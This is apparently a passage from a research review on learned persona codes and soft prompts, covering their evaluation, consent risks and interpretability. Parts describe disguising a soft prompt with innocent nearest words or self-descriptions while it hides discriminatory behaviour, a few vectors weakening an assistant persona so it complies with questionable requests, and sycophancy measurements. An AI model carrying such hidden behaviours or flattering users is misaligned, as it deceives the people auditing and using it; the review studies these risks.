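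A high AUC also doesn't mean an observer could recognise an individual. Perfect scores on all four axes would sort people into only 16 types, so several of the 120 people would share a type. The test measures whether the codes reproduce broad differences between groups, which is a weaker requirement than identifying a persona.

### Refinement and a second model

Refining a code on the person's own posts raised the MBTI result from 0.649 to 0.754 on everyday questions and from 0.729 to 0.782 on interview questions. The refined codes were far from the encoder's predictions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.635. PPlug and DEP did not have this extra step, so the comparison with them is not entirely even. Without refinement, the encoder's codes did no better than PPlug on everyday questions, though they were still clearly ahead on interview questions. For Reddit users, refinement lowered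 the correlation on everyday questions from 0.204 to 0.135.

To test whether the codes would work in another model, the researchers kept the codes and the encoder fixed and trained only a new adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average AUC for the 120 MBTI users was 0.592 with their own codes, 0.492 with another person's code and 0.451 with no code. The 95% interval for the advantage of a user's own code over another person's ran from 0.002 to 0.198, so the effect is probably real but could be tiny.

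The average also hides large differences between the axes. With the right codes, the AUC was 0.642 for thinking versus feeling and 0.632 for sensing versus intuition, but only 0.529 for extraversion versus introversion, where the swapped codes happened to score higher (0.580). If a developer moved a sociable character from one model to the other this way, the character might not stay sociable.

The transfer still shows that the codes contain some information about people that doesn't depend on the inner workings of Qwen. The new adapter was not trained on the held-out people, so it can only have used patterns that their codes share with other people's codes.

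### Style or topic as a rival explanation

The swapped-code control shows that something specific to the person affects the answers, but it may not be personality. Favourite words and subjects help a code predict someone's posts at least as much as temperament does. The encoder in *Personality Latents* also starts from LUAR, a network for recognising authors by their writing. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar method explicitly for style. It trains an encoder to tell authors apart, then turns the encoder's output into a prefix that makes a frozen model write like a given author.

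If introverts on the forum write longer sentences, a code that copies sentence length could produce a correct score for introversion. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with two networks unrelated to authorship. With RoBERTa-large, the refined codes' AUC in the interviews fell from 0.782 to 0.686, and their lead over putting five posts in the prompt shrank to 0.041, which could easily be due to chance. With MiniLM, the refined codes' AUC was 0.790.

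The MiniLM result makes style alone a less likely explanation, but it does little to rule out topic, because MiniLM represents what sentences are about. People who display their type on a forum may also discuss it there, and users of one type may share hobbies. Asking everyone the same interview questions limits the effect of topic, but a code that records an interest in video games can still lead the agent to mention games in an answer about a party.

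The written trait prompt listed the traits that the scorers had predicted from the person's posts, yet the scorers recovered the documented type from the model's answers with an AUC of only 0.655. This may be partly because a small model is bad at acting introverted. The scorers may also rely on features of introverts' posts that have little to do with what people mean by "introverted".

Style and personality overlap, since people perceive extraversion partly through things like an extravert's exclamation marks. The difference matters when an agent has to make decisions, because a character who writes excitedly but declines every invitation is a poor portrayal of an extravert. A better test would remove differences in wording from the answers and then score the choices they describe. Training could also compare people who discussed the same thing, as DEP does with reviews, so that storing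 the topic in a code would help less.

### What separates the codes from one another

The researchers also analysed the codes without generating any text. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, predicted held-out people's types with an AUC of 0.741 for thinking or feeling, 0.687 for extraversion or introversion, 0.647 for judging or perceiving and 0.644 for sensing or intuition. The codes therefore contain information related to each axis, although nobody labelled the axes in training. The probe for extraversion did much better than the Llama answers, which suggests that the new adapter failed to use the information in the code.

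Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of codes, and the four directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.105. *Personality Latents* concludes that the codes store the traits largely independently. This is weak evidence, though, because random directions in 128 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, with an average of about 0.07.

The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the codes vary most. None of the top ten correlated significantly with an MBTI axis after correction for 40 comparisons. The researchers infer that the codes contain information about personality but differ mainly in other ways. This fits the concern about style and topic, which probably vary more between forum users than personality does.

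This finding is less secure because the strongest of the 40 correlations, between the second component and the thinking-or-feeling axis, was 0.393. With 120 people, a correlation of that size would normally pass the test easily, so the analysis may have used fewer people or contain an error. Thinking or feeling might be one of the larger differences between the codes after all. The other three axes seem to be minor differences.

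### Consent and impersonation

A code can be learned from a person's writing without their cooperation. In *Personality Latents*, eight posts of at least 80 characters are enough for a person to be included. The paper warns that people could use the method to impersonate or profile someone without permission. The researchers don't release the codes of real individuals and want any deployment to require the consent of the person represented.

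Removing names from the data offers limited protection. The public copy of the Reddit data had no author identifiers, but it kept each author's five trait scores with the posts. Because no two authors had the same set of scores, the researchers could use the scores to group the posts by author. They did this only to fit one code per person, but someone who wanted to profile the authors could do the same.

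Liu and colleagues suggest that users compute their own vectors and upload only those, so that the company never receives their texts. But the vectors are still personal data. Omi and colleagues' style vectors, for example, were enough to identify individual chess players. A vector of somebody's opinions could be even more sensitive, because it may reveal their politics.

Consent is more complicated when a method compares people. DEP computes each user's code partly from other customers' reviews, so a customer's data can affect someone else's code even if that customer never asked for a personalised model. Qiu and colleagues warn that modelling differences between users may expose sensitive patterns of behaviour, and recommend anonymisation, encryption and clear consent procedures. Huber and colleagues mention manipulative profiling as a risk. Ordinary use can come close to that. In the Alipay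 trial, the company measured success by increases in how much credit people drew on and how much they owed.

Withdrawing consent is simplest when everything learned about a person is in that person's code, as with the separate prefixes that Li and Liang proposed. In *Personality Latents*, deleting the code is enough for somebody who joined after training, because fitting it changed nothing else. But the adapter and the encoder also learned from the posts of people in the training set, and deleting those people's codes does not change either network.

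## Attempts to read what a code contains

A linear probe can detect a trait in a personality code only if researchers have already labelled that trait. Soft prompts seem to offer a more direct method, because their vectors have the same format as word embeddings and a researcher can look up the word nearest to each one.

### The nearest words to a soft prompt

Translating a soft prompt into the vocabulary tokens with the most similar embeddings usually produces gibberish. For a soft prompt that makes a model answer concisely, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) lists "London" and words meaning "of individuals" in Bengali, "to intimidate" in Chinese and "became" in Korean. Their cosine similarities with the soft prompt were all about 0.09. The model, Gemma 3 4B, has embeddings of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. With that many candidates, even a random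 vector would have a best match of about 0.09, assuming the embeddings point evenly in all directions, so the four words are probably coincidences.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, point out that words are so thinly scattered in the embedding space that a trained vector is usually far from all of them. Suppose "kind" is at (1, 0), "cruel" is at (0, 1) and training produces the vector (3, 2.9). The nearest word is "kind", but replacing the vector with it discards the "cruel" component, which is almost as large as the "kind" one. Patel and colleagues note that a prompt made of the nearest words loses all of the soft prompt's performance gain.

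A soft prompt's nearest words can also be readable but misdescribe what the prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. It added a loss term that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text, and repeated this for 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and a piece of computer code. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text almost exactly, and accuracy fell by 2% or less. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

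This is possible because each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. Prompts pulled towards a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy as the ones near irrelevant text.

Nobody can tell whether a code matches its label by inspecting its vectors. A file labelled "highly agreeable" might contain vectors that also make the agent insult anyone who mentions a certain religion, and the words nearest to those vectors would not reveal this. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and reassures customers by showing them the prompt's harmless nearest words, although the prompt discriminates against a minority. Testing would expose such behaviour only if the tester tried the right inputs.

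### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

Another approach is to ask the model what the soft prompt means. The April 2026 study of Gemma tried this with soft prompts whose meaning was known. The researchers gave the model the written instruction "Be concise" and trained four vectors to make the same model produce the same next-token probabilities without it. They measured success by KL closure, the share of the behavioural gap that the vectors remove:

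$$\text{closure} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{with}}}{D_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the target ones, computed with or without the soft prompt. If adding the soft prompt lowers the divergence from 2.0 to 0.06, closure is 97%.

Closure was 97% with the four vectors in their usual place before the user's message. But when the model was asked what the instruction meant, its answers included "Rewrite" and the muddled "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way".

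They then trained four vectors to fill the blank in "Be ___". They switched at random between this frame and others, such as "Act ___", "You should ___" and the blank alone, so that the vectors wouldn't depend on one wording. Closure rose slightly, to 99%, and the model's descriptions became accurate, with one, "Be concise", matching the instruction exactly.

A soft prompt for answering in Spanish showed the difference more clearly. When it came before the message, the model described it in Spanish. With the framed version, the model wrote "Please respond in Spanish", in English. The framed vectors therefore behave more like ordinary words, which a question can mention without triggering the behaviour. For example, someone can ask in English what "respond in Spanish" means and get an English answer.

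The researchers also compared the model's activations using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as brevity, so the active features give a rough list of what the model is representing.

At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The soft prompt placed before the message activated five of these, mostly features that respond to noise and anomalies. The framed soft prompt activated 36, including the main ones for conciseness and brevity. The written instruction for Spanish activated 210 features, of which the soft prompt before the message activated 10 and the framed one 27.

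The 36 shared features are still only 7% of 532, even though the framed prompt reproduced the instruction's effect on the output almost perfectly. The overlap supports the description "concise", but it doesn't show that the code contains nothing else. The count of five is also unreliable, because the autoencoder's error in reconstructing that prompt's activations was roughly 50 times its error for random tokens. It may have missed most of what they contained.

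### A persona without a written instruction

The researchers also tested a behaviour that, unlike conciseness or Spanish, had no existing name. They used the assistant axis, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had found in three larger models. Lu and colleagues wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, asked the models 240 questions under each instruction, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the difference between a model's activations when it answers in its ordinary persona and the average over all the roles. Steering a model away from the assistant end makes it more likely to identify as someone else, and steering it strongly often produces a mystical, theatrical style.

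The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles vary most, but Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation. The Gemma study therefore overstates the finding when it describes the variation between personas as collapsing onto this one dimension. A model's position on the axis indicates how far it is from its usual assistant character, but not which other character it is playing.

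When the researchers steered Gemma away from the assistant end and asked it to describe a perfect morning, it produced literary prose about damp, salt and the insistent rasp of a clock. They then trained four vectors to imitate the steered model. Closure was 76% for the prompt before the message and 66% for the framed one, so this time the frame lowered closure by ten percentage points.

When the researchers asked about the first prompt, the model attributed its style to a William Blake poem called "The Factotum", but Blake wrote no such poem. Its descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which names a real novelist, and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator". Others, such as "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", refer to things the model seems to have made up. A companion summary, *Interpretable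 soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), adds William S. Burroughs to the list and acknowledges that no single description captures the full behaviour.

The description of a brooding narrator is probably the most useful, because a reader can compare it directly with the prose. Someone who knew only the name Iaeb Jagthos could predict hardly anything. Some disagreement between the descriptions is unsurprising, because many characters would fit the target, which was a general movement away from the assistant.

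The study argues that the framed code means something like "become a named character", because it activated features for proper nouns and for literary self-reference. A frame such as "Be ___" might itself invite a character's name, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same frames produced no names with the codes for conciseness or Spanish.

The feature counts are weaker evidence. The steering vector activated 3,579 features. The soft prompt placed before the message activated 21 features, all shared with the steering vector, while the framed prompt activated 92, of which 73 were shared. The framed prompt's overlap is larger because it activated more features. Neither prompt activated the steering vector's top features, which respond to words such as "hypnotic" and "decadent", so the soft prompts seem to produce a similar style through a different internal mechanism.

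### Testing a description by using it

One way to check a description such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard" is to give the model that instruction in place of the code and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) call this plug-in evaluation in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and train only its embedding, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" paired with answers that have the desired quality. The new word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt that always appears inside a sentence. The study suggests that models can describe such words because of this sentence context, though Hewitt and colleagues didn't compare training with and without a sentence.

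To get a full description, they asked the model questions about the new word and had a stronger model condense the answers into a written prompt. They also asked the model for synonyms of the word. The table shows what share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each method closed.

| Quality of the answers | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
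| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to help | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A full description often worked about as well as the trained word. Flattery is the closest of these to a personality trait, and its description was almost as effective. But the stronger model read all of Gemma's replies, so it could have noticed flattery in them as well as statements about flattery. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like".

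Some synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened replies from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A description can therefore work even when people can't learn from it what the code does.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that tests a description while generating it. SALVE trains 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt and samples many versions of each sentence. It tries each version as a real system prompt and keeps the four that best help the model predict the training data before moving on to the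 next sentence.

One test of SALVE used data that gave no visible clue to the trait. Researchers told a model to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained soft prompts on the numbers alone. SALVE's description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that search for text without a soft prompt never named it. A code can therefore hold a trait that no reader would notice in the records used to train it.

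Two prompts can fit the training data almost equally well but produce very different personas elsewhere. On the number sequences, the original instruction gave a loss of 0.410, compared with 0.523 for no prompt. SALVE's descriptions averaged 0.437, and the gibberish from one rival method came close, at 0.452. But when asked for its favourite animal, the model named the right one only 9% of the time with the gibberish as its prompt, compared with 88% with SALVE's descriptions.

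SALVE puts no sentence around its soft prompt, so a frame isn't essential. The system-prompt position may serve the same purpose, because the model has learned to treat text there as instructions. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) also keeps the training format when asking for descriptions. Its soft prompts help a model find objects in images, so the request for a description includes an image. The written prompts obtained this way matched those from the best dedicated search method.

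### What a self-description can miss

If a description reproduces the behaviour, it captures at least part of what the code does, but it can leave out behaviour that the test inputs didn't trigger. For example, "be warm and cooperative" might be an accurate description of the agreeable code that insults members of one religion, and it would pass a test on ordinary conversations, but it omits the insults.

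The code also influences the model while the model describes it, as the descriptions in Spanish showed. This could be a particular problem for personas, since a model playing a secretive or dishonest character might describe itself in character. That didn't happen with the word for wrong answers, which Gemma correctly associated with a "complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But someone who wanted to disguise a code could train it to produce an innocent description, much as Khashabi and colleagues trained theirs to have innocent nearest words. Training in these experiments rewarded only the behaviour, so the results don't show whether a model would describe a disguised code accurately.

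A fluent description can also be wrong. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text, using 539 tasks with known descriptions. The model described a soft prompt for grading film reviews from terrible to great as one for sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. Its descriptions of other unfamiliar tasks, such as telling truthful reviews from deceptive ones, were mostly right.

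When Kongsomjit and colleagues used the translations as prompts for new tasks, the outputs scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts. The translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for an earlier method from *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024). Bad translation explains only part of the loss. Even correct descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so a description can identify the task and still omit most of what makes the soft prompt effective.

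The same is probably true of a code for a real person. A description such as "a sarcastic retired teacher" might be accurate but leave out the details that made the code predict that person's writing. Unlike Marie Curie or J.G. Ballard, a private individual has no famous name to supply those details.

### Counting vectors instead of reading them

Nordby's method counts how many soft-prompt vectors a behaviour needs, which doesn't require reading the code. The count stops when the loss reaches a chosen threshold or, if there is no natural threshold, when adding another vector no longer helps noticeably.

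In one experiment, Nordby measured how far a chat model is from its state before chat training. Nordby trained soft prompts to make TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, predict ordinary web text again. Without a soft prompt, the chat version had a loss of 2.334, compared with 2.310 for the original. A soft prompt of four vectors lowered the chat version's loss to 2.307. Soft prompts also improved the original, which still had a slightly lower loss when both versions were given 64 vectors (2.285 against 2.294).

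So a few vectors undid much of what chat training had done to the model's predictions. With them, the model still tended to write dialogues, but as the assistant it was far more willing to go along with questionable requests. The default assistant persona was easy to weaken, at least in this small model. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about much larger models, which drifted away from the persona in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

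A model with 160 million weights was still getting better at predicting recorded chess games as the number of vectors reached 1,024, but it struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suspects that the extra vectors mainly improved surface features such as the format of the moves. A long code for a person could likewise record their style rather than their character.

By this measure, the theatrical persona was further from Gemma's default than conciseness was. At a threshold of 90% closure, four vectors were enough for conciseness but not for the persona. But the result depends on the threshold, and two very different personas can be the same distance from the default.

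### Searching for a persona prompt in words

A developer can avoid unreadable vectors by searching for a prompt made of real words, but the resulting prompt may still make no sense. Patel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find five-word prompts that make a small model classify film reviews. The best prompt, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", was 81% accurate. When they also rewarded fluency, the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71%.

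Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, apply this kind of search to personas. They first find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. They then start with 100 random eight-token prompts and use gradients to choose promising tokens to swap in. They keep the prompts that best push the activations away from the trait, with varying weight on how probable the text is, and repeat the swapping and selection 1,000 times.

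Llama 3.1 8B preferred the sycophantic answer in 72.5% of cases without a prompt and in 70.5% with a handwritten instruction. The prompts that the search found reduced this to 49.9%, but the most effective prompts were mostly incoherent. One that reduced sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher".

Starting from a sensible sentence gave more readable results. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" had a sycophancy rate of 71.2%, and the search changed it to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which had a rate of 51.7%. The two mean almost the same thing, so their meaning can't explain the improvement.

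Saini and colleagues traced the effect of some prompts to a stray "b". The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", so the "b" made the model more likely to choose the other answer. They treat a rate of 50% as perfect neutrality, but a model that picked letters at random would also score 50%.
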